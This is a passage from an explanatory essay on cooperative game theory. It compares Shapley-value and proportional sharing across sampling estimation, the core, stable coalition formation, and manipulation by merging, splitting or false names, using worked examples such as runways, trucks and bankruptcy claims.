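The problem of small shares also gets worse as the group grows, because a fixed total is divided among more members. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) derives the required accuracy for a model in which the players supply data. With I players, the relative error goes to zero as I grows if the absolute error shrinks faster than (log I)/I.

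### When a relative guarantee is possible

Liben-Nowell and colleagues proved that sampling can guarantee a small relative error in games that are both monotone and supermodular. A game is monotone if a new member never lowers a group's worth, and supermodular if a member's marginal contribution never falls as the group it joins grows. The savings in the truck example have both properties, since the first member to join saves nothing and each later one saves a fee of 60.

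In such a game, a member makes its largest contribution when it joins last, which happens in 1/n of the orders. Its other contributions are not negative, so its share s is at least 1/n of that largest contribution. No contribution can therefore exceed ns, so a small share cannot depend on a rare but very large contribution.

The average squared contribution is therefore at most ns × s, so the variance is at most (n − 1)s². This means 4n(n − 1)/ε² orders are enough to bring every estimate within a fraction ε of the true share with probability at least 3/4. For an error of 10%, that is 36,000 orders for ten members and almost 4 million for a hundred. Repeating the whole procedure and taking the median for each member raises the probability.

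Liben-Nowell and colleagues later acknowledged in a note that their original proof contained an error and that Maleki's thesis had a correct version. Maleki had objected that the variance can be as high as a quarter of the squared range. But it reaches that level only if the average is halfway between the extremes, and here the average can be as low as 1/n of the maximum, so the bound of (n − 1)s² holds.

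The same reasoning works if a member contributes most when it joins first. Bei and colleagues prove such a relative guarantee for members who share resources with diminishing returns.

Without supermodularity, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose there are 30 members. Every group of 16 or more earns 1, a group of 15 earns 1 only if it excludes member i, and smaller groups earn nothing. Member i is then a null player: it adds nothing to any group, so its share is zero. If a single group of 15 without i earned 0 instead of 1, member i would add 1 by joining it, and its share would no longer be zero. But there are 77,558,760 groups of 15 without i, and the change can't be detected without checking the one that differs. Liben-Nowell and colleagues used this kind of example to show that no polynomial number of checks is enough. Their result holds even if P = NP, because it concerns only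 how many worths a method has to look up.

Without monotonicity, positive and negative contributions can cancel and leave a share at or near zero, where even a tiny absolute error is a large relative error. Liben-Nowell and colleagues suggest first subtracting each member's stand-alone worth. In a supermodular game, the remaining gains from cooperation are always monotone, so sampling can estimate each member's share of them with a guaranteed bound on relative error.

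### Dividing a university's research score

*Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (Lupia, Mendicelli and colleagues, 2017) tested these methods on Italy's research assessment for 2011–2014 (the VQR). Each university submitted up to two publications per researcher and assigned each publication to only one of its authors. The government then funded universities in proportion to their total scores. The assessment agency also published department scores, and these depended on which co-author the university had happened to name.

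Lupia and colleagues proposed dividing a university's score among its researchers by the Shapley value. They took a group's worth to be the highest total score its members could achieve by assigning their publications among themselves. The amount a researcher adds to a group can fall but not rise as the group grows, because co-authors may already be using the shared publications. The researcher's Shapley share therefore lies between what they add to the group of all the others and what they would score alone.

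In one example, three agents would earn 3, 3 and 1 alone. The first two compete for the same item, so they earn only 5 together, and all three earn 6. The third agent adds 1 to every group, so its share is exactly 1. The other two each add between 2 and 3, and each has a share of 2.5.

Sapienza University of Rome had 3,562 researchers and 5,909 publications in the assessment. More than 2,400 of the researchers were in the position of the third agent or had no publications to submit, so their shares needed no sampling. The others formed 159 separate networks of co-authors, and Lupia and colleagues could treat each network as its own game. The largest had 685 researchers, the next largest 15, and the rest fewer than ten.

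For the network of 685 researchers, they used Hoeffding's inequality to choose the sample size. The inequality bounds the absolute error, so to express the error as a percentage of each researcher's share, they needed a lower bound on that share. They calculated one by going through subsets of each researcher's co-authors instead of all subsets of the network. This worked for the 681 researchers with at most 19 co-authors in the network, and they used a cruder bound for the other four.

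The sampling took 11.75 hours on a server running 24 parallel threads, and estimated the shares to within 5% of their true values with 99% probability. Lupia and colleagues estimated that sampling with the sample size from Liben-Nowell and colleagues would have taken 3.33 years. The 11.75 hours exclude computing the lower bounds, which took about 160 hours, so the faster method took about a week in total.

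Lupia and colleagues call their game supermodular, although each researcher adds less to larger groups. The slower method's guarantee still applies, because each researcher contributes most when joining first. In tests on networks of 15, 23 and 26 researchers, the method's largest error was about 1%, far below the permitted 30%.

### Getting more from each sample

Unlike simple random sampling, stratified sampling can use what the group knows about the game. It divides a member's possible contributions into classes, for example by the member's position in the order, and samples each class separately. In the truck example, a member's contribution depends only on whether it joins first, so one draw from each position gives the exact share. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) lists several refinements, including methods that adapt the sample as results come in.

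*Adalina* (2026) analyses another technique, paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled group together with the group of everyone left out. Pairing a joining order with its reverse has a similar effect. In the highway game, one of the two cities on a road completes it in the first order and the other completes it in the reverse, so a single pair of orders gives everyone's exact share. The error bound in *Adalina* still depends on the number of evaluations multiplied by the square of the error, as Hoeffding's does, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many evaluations.

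*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) cites several other recent estimators, including regression-adjusted Monte Carlo. This method fits a simpler game to the sampled worths, using one whose Shapley shares are easy to compute. It then uses sampling only to estimate the shares for the difference between the original game and the simpler one. Because the Shapley value is additive, adding the two sets of shares gives an estimate for the original game. The method works best when the simpler game fits closely.

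### Using an estimate as a bill

For voting bodies with ordinary numbers of votes, dynamic programming largely answers Deng and Papadimitriou's objection that a fair division should not take a supercomputer. The objection is stronger where each group's worth is hard to calculate. Each sampled order of n members requires the worths of n groups. For a delivery route with 15 stops, 18,445 orders would require 276,675 route lengths, while calculating every group's worth exactly would require only 32,767. At that accuracy, sampling saves work only from about 19 members upward. With 100 stops, sampling would require more than 1.8 million route calculations, which may be feasible for a computer using a fast approximate method. Engineers who must design a hypothetical water plant for each group and estimate its cost could not do that many.

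Maleki suggests a version of the Shapley value in which a member's share also reflects how much that member adds to the difficulty of computing the groups' worths. He applied it to apartments that share a discount for coordinating their air conditioning.

An estimate also satisfies only some of Shapley's axioms exactly. The estimated shares add up to the full amount, and a null player always gets zero, but interchangeable members can get different amounts. In 600 random orders of the prize example, B might complete the winning group 108 times and C 94 times, which would give B 10.80 and C 9.40 instead of 10 each. Matsui and Matsui describe a way to adjust estimates in voting games so that a larger member never gets less than a smaller one. That would not correct this error, because B is larger than C and already gets more.

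A second sample would produce a different bill, so the members need to agree on the random numbers beforehand, for example by taking them from a public lottery draw. Otherwise whoever runs the calculation could try many samples and keep the most favourable one. In the Electoral College example, choosing the best of 1,000 samples of 18,445 orders for the largest state would typically raise its share by about 0.7% of the prize.

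Once the random numbers are fixed, any member with the worth of every group in the sample can repeat the calculation. A member can spot-check a few of these values if they come from a known formula or a public price list. If they come from another member's private estimates, repeating the arithmetic is not enough to check whether the estimates are right. Under the proportional rule, a member only has to check the total and everyone's sizes.

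## Does either rule keep the group together, and which coalitions form?

Members may accept that a bill is correct and still leave because they could do better without the others. A division in the core gives no subset a reason to leave. Under this test, the whole group has already formed, and any subset that leaves can divide its own cost or gain however it likes. But people often choose their partners knowing that a fixed rule will divide whatever they earn together. A group may stay together under one of these assumptions and break up under the other.

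### Falling average cost

Suppose again that cost depends only on total size, so a group of size x costs u(x) and the whole group, of size W, costs u(W). Under the proportional rule, everybody pays u(W)/W per unit. On its own, a subset of size x would pay u(x)/x per unit. Proportional shares are therefore in the core exactly when no subset has a lower average cost than the whole group.

Under the proportional rule, no subset can pay less by leaving if u is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds no more to the cost than the one before. A concave curve that starts at zero never falls below the straight line from the origin to the point (W, u(W)). At size x, that line has height x × u(W)/W, which is the subset's proportional share, so the subset would pay at least that much on its own. In the truck example, the whole group pays 20 per pallet, while A and B would pay 22 per pallet without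 C, and C would pay 70 per pallet alone. For a gain, the same argument works if u is convex, because the average gain then rises with size.

Shapley proved in *Cores of Convex Games* (1971) that the Shapley value is in the core of every convex game. A game is convex, or supermodular, if a player's marginal contribution never falls as the group grows. The result does not require players to have sizes.

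To see why, suppose the members join in any order and each receives what it adds on arrival. When a member of some subset S arrives, convexity means it adds at least as much as it would if only the earlier members of S were there. The amounts that the members of S would add if they joined without anyone else sum to v(S), so S receives at least v(S) in every order. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so it also gives S at least v(S).

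For costs the condition is reversed: a member must never add more cost to a larger group than to a smaller one. A cost that is a concave function of the group's total size meets this condition, so the Shapley shares of the truck bill (50, 40 and 30) and the proportional shares (60, 40 and 20) are both in the core.

### Runways

The rules give different results when cost does not depend on total size. In a well-known case that Littlechild and Owen analysed in 1973, several users share an airport runway. A runway long enough for the largest aircraft serves all the others too, so a group pays only for the longest runway that any member needs.

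Suppose three users need runways that would cost 12, 18 and 60 separately, but together they pay 60 for a shared one. Their stand-alone costs add up to 90, so dividing the 60 in proportion to those costs charges each user two thirds of its own cost, or 8, 12 and 40. The two smaller users then pay 20 together, but a runway for just the two of them would cost 18, so they would do better to leave.

The Shapley value divides the runway section by section. All three users need the first section, which costs 12, so each pays 4. The two larger users also need the next section, which costs 6, so each pays 3 more. Only the largest needs the rest, so it pays the full 42. The total shares are 4, 7 and 49. The smaller users now pay 11 together and have no reason to leave, and the largest still saves 11 compared with building its own runway.

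The Shapley value is in the core for any set of runway costs, because a new user adds only the length beyond the longest runway already planned, and that extra length never increases as the group grows. The proportional rule fails because it charges the largest user 40, although including that user adds 42 to the total cost. The smaller users pay the other 2.

### Awkward loads

In other cases, only the proportional shares are in the core. Suppose a carrier charges A, B and C 10 per pallet with no fixed fee. It has no vehicle for exactly four pallets, so it charges for five. A has three pallets and C has one, so together they would pay 50. Every other group would pay 10 per pallet, which comes to 60 for all three.

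Proportional shares of 30, 20 and 10 are in the core, since no group can get a price below 10 per pallet. The Shapley shares are 31.67, 16.67 and 11.67. In one of the six joining orders, A joins second, after C, and adds 40 instead of 30. In another, C joins second, after A, and adds 20 instead of 10. B pays less than its proportional share because it turns their awkward load of four pallets into an ordinary load of six. But A and C could have avoided the awkward load by not sharing a truck with only each other. Each would pay less alone, so the Shapley shares are not in the core.

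### Rivals for the same partner

In the prize example with a quota of 4, A can win 60 with either B or C. For a division to be in the core, A and B must together receive at least 60, which leaves nothing for C. A and C must also together receive at least 60, so B gets nothing either, and the only division in the core gives A everything.

Neither rule keeps the group together at the original quota. Both give A and B a combined 50 of the 60, so A could exclude C, offer B slightly more than its share and keep the rest. If the quota rises to 5, the Shapley shares of 30, 30 and 0 are in the core, but the proportional shares are not, because they give C 10 even though A and B can win without it. At a quota of 6, only the full group can win, and both divisions are in the core.

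A division outside the core is not always bad. The core gives A the whole prize, as price competition did in Shapley's glove market, and many people would think that too harsh. Some games also have no core. If any two of three equal-sized members can win a prize of 60, each pair must receive at least 60 to have no reason to leave, which would require a total of 90. Some pair could therefore gain by leaving under any rule.

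Rivalry matters in a similar way in *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers* (Cho and Yi, 2011), which studies how online video providers and their customers should divide the money saved when customers' computers pass files to one another. Earlier work had found that with a single provider, the Shapley value is in the core if each extra customer saves more than the last. Cho and Yi proved that with two or more such providers, it never is. All the customers should then help a single provider, so the other providers add nothing to the whole group, but the Shapley value still pays them for what they could have added to smaller groups.

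In one of Cho and Yi's examples, all the customers together can save provider P 1 unit of cost, or provider Q two thirds of a unit. Under their formula, the Shapley value of the full group gives the customers about 0.71, P 0.18 and Q 0.11. P and the customers could save the whole unit without Q, but together they receive only 0.89. If they excluded Q and applied the Shapley value to the smaller group, P would get 0.40 and the customers 0.60. P would therefore prefer to exclude Q, but the customers would prefer to keep it because it gives them an alternative to P.

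### Choosing partners under a fixed rule

P and its customers disagree because the rule also divides the smaller group's saving. If they could bargain freely, P could compensate the customers and both would gain by leaving Q out. When members can't renegotiate, the test is whether a stable partition exists, which is a division of the members into coalitions such that no set of members would all strictly gain by forming a new one. Economists call these hedonic games because each member cares only about which coalition it belongs to.

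Under the proportional rule, a member of size wᵢ who joins coalition S receives

wᵢ × v(S) / (total size of S).

A member's own size is the same in every coalition, so each member prefers the coalition with the highest worth per unit of size. All members therefore rank coalitions in the same order, even though their sizes and the amounts they receive may be very different.

This makes it easy to construct a stable partition. One procedure picks the coalition with the highest worth per unit, sets its members aside, and repeats this with the remaining members until nobody is left. No set of members can then all gain by forming a new coalition. When the procedure placed the first member of any set, the whole set was still available, so the coalition it picked had at least as high a worth per unit as that set would have. That member therefore cannot gain by leaving. For costs, the procedure picks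 the coalition with the lowest cost per unit instead.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Suzanne Scotchmer used this argument in 1988 for partnerships that share profits equally. It assumes nothing about how worth depends on size. It also works for dividing in proportion to stand-alone cost or worth, because those amounts stay the same from one coalition to another too.

The procedure can leave useful members out. In the prize example with a quota of 4, A and C would earn 15 per unit together, A and B would earn 12, and the full group would earn 10. A and C therefore form a coalition and receive 45 and 15. B gets nothing because it is larger than C and would take a larger share of the prize. The same reasoning appears in Gamson's law, a theory of how political parties form governments. Excluding B wastes nothing, since the prize is 60 either way. In the runway example, however, the two smaller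 users pay 60% of their combined stand-alone cost as a pair, compared with two thirds in the full group. They therefore build their own runway for 18, the largest user builds another for 60, and the total cost rises from 60 to 78.

Hoefer and Jiamjitrak, in *On Proportional Allocation in Hedonic Games*, studied the proportional rule for joint projects such as scientific papers, with each person's influence or reputation serving as their size. They showed that a stable partition always exists, and that the members can reach one from any starting point in a number of moves that grows in proportion to the number of people. Finding one takes about m log m steps for m possible projects, mostly to sort them by profit per unit of influence. That is fast if the list of projects is short. If every subset of 30 people is a possible project, m is more than a billion, so choosing partners can require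 knowing the worths of as many coalitions as the Shapley value does, even though each coalition's shares are trivial to compute.

### How much a stable partition can waste

People in a stable partition may earn far less in total than they could in other coalitions. Hoefer and Jiamjitrak measure this by the price of anarchy, the best possible total divided by the total in the worst stable partition. If members share equally, its maximum is k, the number of people in the largest project.

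The case of k = 2 needs only four people. Suppose Ann and Ben can earn 20 together, Cat and Dan can earn 20, and Ben and Cat can earn 22. No other project earns anything. With equal shares, Ben and Cat would get 11 each as a pair, instead of 10 with their other partners. They pair up, Ann and Dan earn nothing, and the total is 22 instead of 40. As the 22 gets closer to 20, the ratio of the best possible total to the actual total gets closer to 2.

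With unequal sizes, the loss has no limit. Suppose Ann and Dan each have a size of 99, and Ben and Cat each have a size of 1. Ann and Ben can earn 100 together, as can Cat and Dan, but Ben and Cat can earn only 4. Ben would get 1 from working with Ann and 2 from working with Cat. Ben and Cat therefore choose each other, and the four earn 4 in total instead of 200. Ann would be willing to pay Ben 10 to stay, but the rule does not allow it.

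If someone can assign the sizes, as an online platform might when crediting its contributors, unequal sizes can also reduce the waste. In the first example, if Cat and Dan each have size 3 and Ann and Ben each have size 1, Ben would get only 5.5 of the 22 from working with Cat, so he stays with Ann for 10. The two good pairs form and earn 40 in total. Each pair still splits its 20 equally because its members have the same size, so the unequal sizes affect only how Ben and Cat would have split the 22.

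Hoefer and Jiamjitrak generalise this for games in which any project earns more per member than a smaller project made up of some of the same people. Let n be the number of people, s the number in the smallest project and α the largest size divided by the smallest. There are then sizes that keep the price of anarchy to at most

k² / (k − 1 + αˢᐟⁿ),

or 1 if the formula gives less than that. For ten people who work in pairs, a ratio of 32 between the largest and smallest sizes brings the bound down from 2 to 1.33, and a ratio of 243 guarantees the best total. For twenty people the guarantee requires a ratio of 59,049. Smaller ratios may be enough in particular cases, but Hoefer and Jiamjitrak also found games where making the best partition stable requires a ratio of at least n − 1, and games outside this class where every choice of sizes leaves some waste.

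A platform that assigns sizes to steer people into the right teams can no longer argue that size measures what a member contributes. Cat's size of 3 doesn't measure her work, and if she and Ben did collaborate, he would have good reason to object to receiving a quarter of the profit.

### Shared rooms and taxis

Losses look smaller in *Quantifying Inefficiency of Fair Cost-Sharing Mechanisms for Sharing Economy* (Chau and Elbassioni, 2015), which compares the total cost of the worst stable partition with the lowest possible total. In their model, people share hotel rooms, taxis or travel passes in groups of at most K. Adding a person never lowers a group's cost, and anyone can form a new group without competing for a room or a taxi.

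| Rule | Does a stable partition always exist? | How the worst ratio of costs grows with K |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Yes | Like log K |
| In proportion to stand-alone cost | Yes | Like log K |
| Equal savings | Yes | At most like √K × log K |
| By use of each part | Not always | Like K in general, log K under some conditions |

The argument for equal shares is short. Take a group of K people from the cheapest partition, and let C be its cost. In a stable partition, at least one of them must pay no more than C/K, or they would all gain by forming this group. Set that person aside. The other K − 1 could form a group that costs at most C, so one of them must pay no more than C/(K − 1). Continuing in this way, the K people pay at most

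C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

in total. For a taxi with four seats, the worst stable partition therefore costs at most 2.08 times as much as the cheapest. Chau and Elbassioni found that the same bound holds for shares in proportion to stand-alone cost when K is 6 or less. For larger groups, they proved a bound of log K + 2, which is about 5.9 for 50 people.

These figures are not directly comparable with those for joint projects, because a small percentage increase in cost can eliminate most of the savings. If separate taxis cost 100 in total and the best sharing arrangement costs 90, people who all travel alone pay only 11% more than the minimum but save nothing.

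Division by use splits the fare for each stretch of road equally among the passengers in the taxi at the time. Under this rule there may be no stable partition of the passengers, even with only two to a taxi. Chau and Elbassioni describe an odd number of passengers whose routes form a loop. Each can share with either neighbour but pays less with the next passenger than with the previous one. Because the number is odd, at least one passenger is always left alone. The passenger just before that one is either alone too or sharing with the previous passenger at a higher fare, so the two pair up, which can leave somebody else alone.

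This method is also called Shapley cost-sharing, but it is not the Shapley value of the groups' total costs. For two people, the Shapley value splits the saving equally, as does the equal savings rule in the table, under which a stable partition always exists. The taxi example therefore does not show whether the Shapley value itself can rule out a stable partition.

### Agreement among members

Equal shares, proportional shares and equal savings guarantee a stable partition because the members of a coalition agree about which alternatives are better. Pycia (2010), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, showed when such agreement is necessary. He calls preferences pairwise aligned if any two people rank the coalitions that contain them both in the same order. In his model, shares depend on a coalition's membership and total output, and each member's share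 rises continuously and without limit as output grows. If every group of three people can form a coalition, such a rule guarantees a stable partition for all possible outputs if and only if it produces pairwise aligned preferences for all possible outputs.

Pycia gives an example with two firms, F and G, and two workers. Each coalition divides its output by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a bargaining rule that gives each member the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. The shares for one set of outputs are as follows.

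| Coalition | Firm | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F with both workers | 9.4 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| F with worker 1 | 13.1 | 13.9 | |
| F with worker 2 | 13.9 | | 11.1 |
| G with both workers | 18.6 | 13.0 | 11.4 |

If G employs both workers, worker 1 leaves for F and earns 13.9 instead of 13.0. F would rather have worker 2, who by now would lose almost nothing by moving, and replaces worker 1. Both workers then gain by going back to G, where worker 2 earns 11.4 instead of 11.1, and the cycle starts again. No partition is stable. But with equal shares and the same outputs, G employs both workers, each member of that coalition gets 14.3, and nobody can do better.

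The members of these coalitions do not disagree about any pair of them, so checking for alignment at only one set of outputs would miss the problem. They do disagree when F and both workers together produce 39 instead of 27. F then prefers to employ both workers, which gives F 14.2 instead of 13.1, while worker 1 prefers to be the only employee, which gives worker 1 13.9 instead of 13.4.

Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Solidarity to achieve stability*, express a similar idea as a principle of fairness. Under their solidarity axiom, no existing member may gain while another loses when new members join a coalition, even if the amount to divide changes at the same time. They proved that any rule with this property guarantees a stable partition if every subset of members can form a coalition. Their result also covers some rules that Pycia's theorem does not, because it allows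 one member to be indifferent to a change that another prefers.

Solidarity is equivalent to two simpler conditions. If the amount to divide rises, nobody's share may fall. If some members leave with their shares, applying the rule to what remains must give the others the same shares as before. The proportional rule meets both conditions. In the truck example, if C pays its 20 and drops out of the calculation, A and B still owe 60 and 40 of the remaining 100. Gallo and Inarra used the same two conditions earlier, in *Rationing rules and stable coalition structures*, for groups whose members claim more than there is to divide. They stated that the conditions were both necessary and sufficient for stability, a claim that Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues correct.

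### When a newcomer helps one member and hurts another

Neither theorem applies to the Shapley value, because the shares it assigns depend on what smaller groups could earn as well as on the total. The Shapley value can also produce the kind of disagreement that solidarity rules out.

Let X, Y and Z be three members of equal size who earn nothing alone. X and Y can earn 10 together, and so can X and Z. Y and Z together earn nothing, and all three together can earn 12.

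| Coalition | Proportional shares | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| X and Z | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| X, Y and Z | 4, 4, 4 | 7.33, 2.33, 2.33 |

When Z joins X and Y, X's Shapley share rises from 5 to 7.33 and Y's falls from 5 to 2.33. X gains because it now has two possible partners. Under the proportional rule, X's and Y's shares both fall from 5 to 4.

In this example, the group earns more when X and Y disagree about leaving. Under proportional sharing, they agree to leave the full group and together earn 10, while Z earns nothing. Under Shapley sharing, Y would like to leave with X, but X would lose 2.33 by going, so the three stay together and earn 12.

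The full group holds together only because the rule is fixed. X and Y together receive 9.67 in the full group but could earn 10 without Z, so the Shapley shares are outside the core. If they could bargain freely, they could leave and split the 10 into 7.5 for X and 2.5 for Y. Under the rule, they would have to split it equally, which X would refuse.

Shapley sharing does not ensure that the full group forms, either. If X and Y start as a pair, Y will refuse to admit Z, and X gains nothing by swapping Y for Z. The pair is also stable, so the result depends on who meets first.

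With three members, there is always at least one stable partition under Shapley sharing. Each pair splits its gain equally, so members agree about which pair is best. If all three members get more in the full group than they would if the best pair formed, nobody wants to leave the full group. Otherwise, the best pair is stable, or everyone stays alone if no pair gains anything.

With four members, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose there are two firms, D and E, and two workers, K and L. D can earn 10 with K or 8 with L. E can earn 6 with K alone, nothing with L alone, and 15 with both. Any larger group earns the most its members can make by splitting into these teams. The coalitions that matter most have the following Shapley shares.

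| Coalition | Worth | D | E | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and K | 10 | 5 | | 5 | |
| D and L | 8 | 4 | | | 4 |
| E, K and L | 15 | | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| All four | 15 | 3.33 | 3 | 5.33 | 3.33 |

If E employs both workers, L leaves for D and earns 4 instead of 3. D then replaces L with K, and both D and K get 5. Now K and L can both gain by returning to E. The full group doesn't stay together either, because D and L would get 4 each by leaving together. The four members can be divided into coalitions in 15 ways, and in every case some of them would gain by forming a new coalition. If the members were of equal size and shared proportionally, E, K and L would get 5 each and stay together.

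Pycia had already noted in *Essays on Economic Design and Coalition Formation* (2006) that there may be no stable partition if coalitions share by the Shapley value. Cho and Yi also describe a case with two providers and two customers in which coalitions break up and re-form in a cycle.

Some procedures avoid such cycles by using a weaker idea of stability. In Zhu and Han (2026), *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation*, a coalition splits only if some member has a negative Shapley share, and two coalitions merge only if that raises their total. The process reaches a partition where no further split or merger is allowed. The partition with E, K and L together and D alone already meets this standard, but D and L would both gain by pairing up. The procedure therefore suits a system whose designer controls who may leave, such as a network of machines, better than one whose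 members are free to go.

### When everyone welcomes a newcomer

In convex games, the full group is stable under Shapley sharing because everyone does at least as well in it as in any smaller coalition. When a newcomer joins, the people before each existing member in any joining order either stay the same or now include the newcomer. In a convex game, the member therefore adds at least as much as before, so its average contribution, which is its Shapley share, cannot fall. For example, the two smaller runway users would pay 6 and 12 as a pair, but pay only 4 and 7 once the largest joins. *Coalition Formation and Stability* also applies the Shapley value within each coalition and looks for conditions under which the full group forms.

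The proportional rule has the same property if adding a member never raises the average cost per unit. In the truck group, the charge per pallet falls from 30 for A alone to 22 for A and B together and 20 for all three.

Many groups grow over time, so it matters whether newcomers are welcome. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, discuss pools such as the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, through which countries share the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Admitting another country may lower the total cost of risk and still leave some existing members worse off. If all the participants are averse to risk, in the sense that diversification lowers their measured risk, some division of the savings is always in the core. But a particular rule may not produce that division, or protect existing members when the pool expands.

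Blier-Wong and Lauzier found that most rules, including the Shapley value applied to each successive pool, give no general protection of this kind. Their own proportional rule, which divides the savings in proportion to the risk each participant contributes, doesn't either. But they identify conditions under which it does, roughly that each participant's proportional part of the combined losses becomes less variable as the pool grows. A pool can also write this rule into its founding contract without knowing who will join later. Its members would still have to check that the condition holds for each newcomer, since a country exposed to the same hurricanes as everyone else adds much more risk than one on another continent.

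## Can members gain by splitting up or merging?

Members of a coalition can often choose how many parties they count as. Two towns can form one water authority, and a company can enter a venture through several subsidiaries. Even if merging or splitting leaves the total cost or gain unchanged, it can change how much each party pays or receives.

Under the proportional rule, members who merge or split up keep the same total share, because their combined size doesn't change. If B and C in the truck group merge, the new member has three of the six pallets and pays 60, the sum of their separate charges of 40 and 20. Under the Shapley value, B and C pay 40 and 30 separately. Once they merge, only two members share the fixed fee, so the merged member pays 30 of the fee and 30 for its pallets. Their joint bill falls from 70 to 60, and A's rises from 50 to 60.

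In the prize example with a quota of 4, merging raises B and C's combined Shapley share from 20 to 30, because A can no longer win with just one of them.

The proportional rule keeps members from gaining by splitting up or merging only if a merged member's size equals the sum of its parts' sizes. Stand-alone costs don't add up this way, since B and C would pay 80 and 70 for separate trucks but only 90 for a shared one. If the group divides the bill in proportion to stand-alone cost, merging cuts their joint charge from 75 to 60, a bigger gain than under the Shapley value.

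### Which rules are safe?

Economists have mostly studied this question for bankruptcy, where creditors' claims add up to at least as much as the estate, the amount available to pay them. Barry O'Neill proved in 1982 that only the proportional rule is immune to merging and splitting and also meets three other conditions: equal claims get equal awards, adding creditors with no claim makes no difference, and awards change continuously with the claims at one or more points.

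de Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, showed that these extra conditions are unnecessary. Take any rule that divides the whole estate, never gives a negative award and works for any number of creditors. If merging or splitting claims never changes the total that goes to the people involved, the rule must be proportional.

A small example shows most of the proof. Suppose three creditors have claims of 3, 2 and 1 on an estate of 3, and they split these into six claims of 1. If equal claims get equal awards, each small claim gets 0.5. If splitting also leaves each creditor's total unchanged, the original claims must get 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

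De Frutos also proved that equal claims must get equal awards. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims but Ann gets more. If everyone except Ann merges, Ann's award stays the same, and if everyone except Bob merges, Bob's award stays the same. Ann therefore gets more against a single merged rival than Bob gets against an identical one. If each of them then splits the claim into two halves, one in Ann's name and one in Bob's, the two situations become identical. The total award for the two halves must then be the same in both, contradicting the assumption that Ann gets more.

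A related result covers the truck bill, which is not a bankruptcy problem. In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2003) allow the amount being divided to depend on the members' total size, as a joint cost does. They use Hervé Moulin's 1985 condition that no group can change its total share by moving size around among its own members. With a fixed set of three or more members, and a mild limit on how extreme shares can be, every rule that meets this condition gives each member a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its size. Neither the fixed amount nor the rate can depend on how the total size is distributed.

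Equal division also passes the test, because it consists only of fixed amounts. Moulin's 1987 axioms for dividing a surplus include a condition of this kind, which is why they allow both equal and proportional division. Only the proportional rule passes if we also require that the shares add up to the whole amount and that a member of size zero gets nothing.

The Shapley shares of the truck bill also have this form: each member pays 20 plus 10 per pallet. If B hands half a pallet to C, they still pay 70 between them. Their joint bill falls only if one of them hands over everything and no longer needs the truck, because the fee is then split two ways instead of three and they pay one share of it instead of two.

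Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. Ju and colleagues need to rule out only transfers between two members. *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja et al., 2022) finds that when claims are positive fractions or whole numbers, ruling out merging and splitting by identical creditors is enough. *On proportionality in multi-issue problems with crossed claims* (2022) extends the approach to creditors with claims on several estates, and notes that Chun's 1988 axioms for the proportional rule also relied on non-manipulability.

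Other bankruptcy rules may prevent creditors from gaining by splitting or by merging, but not both. An example from *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) has claims of 1, 1 and 2 and an estate of 2. If creditors get equal awards, capped at their claims, each gets 2/3. The largest creditor can then split its claim into two claims of 1 and get 1 in total. If creditors take equal losses instead, the awards are 1/3, 1/3 and 4/3, and the two small creditors can merge and get 1 instead of 2/3. Under the proportional rule, the two small creditors together get 1 and the large one gets 1, whether or not they split or merge.

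A member can still lie about its size. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, consider creditors who must pay to support their claims. Under the proportional rule, claiming an extra pound can raise a creditor's award by almost a pound or by almost nothing, depending on the other claims. Zumer and colleagues therefore find that the rule ensures honest claims only if true claims cost nothing to prove and false ones cost at least their full amount.

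The contested garment rule from the Talmud does better than the proportional rule at discouraging false claims. With two creditors, it gives each the amount the other does not claim and splits the rest equally. An extra pound of claim then always brings 50 pence, so creditors have no reason to lie if proving a true pound costs at most 50 pence and supporting a false one costs at least that. The proportional rule's resistance to splitting and merging matters most when the sizes of claims are easy to check but the claimants' identities are not.

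### Extra names in a vote

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies members who divide their weight among several names. For example, one person can open many accounts on the internet, and a political party can split in two before an election, hoping that its voters divide between the new parties.

In their simplest examples, three members of size 2 share a prize by the Shapley value, and one of them splits into two members of size 1. For a prize of 60, the results are as follows.

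| Quota | Share before the split | Joint share after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |

At a quota of 6, every member is necessary, so the prize is divided equally among all the names, including both halves of a member who has split. At a quota of 5, the other two members need only one of the halves, so the halves compete with each other.

Splitting can also bring Shapley shares closer to proportional ones. In the earlier prize example with a quota of 6, A, B and C get 20 each. A can raise its share to 36 by splitting into three members of size 1. If B then splits into two, six equal members share the prize, and A, B and C get 30, 20 and 10.

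A member that splits in two can at most double its Shapley share. If one part completes the winning group in some joining order, it still does so when the other part is removed and the first is given the member's full size. Removing a name from a random order leaves a random order, so neither part can get more than the original member did. Aziz and colleagues tightened this limit to a factor of 2n/(n + 1) for a game that starts with n members, and found that splitting can also shrink the share by a factor of up to (n + 1)/2. With three members these factors are 1.5 and 2, which the examples at quotas of 6 and 5 reach exactly.

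Splitting can raise or lower a member's share. Suppose two members of size 5 face a quota of 6, so each gets half of the prize. One of them can raise its share to two thirds by splitting into two, but if it splits into five members of size 1, the five together get only one sixth.

### Pools of stake

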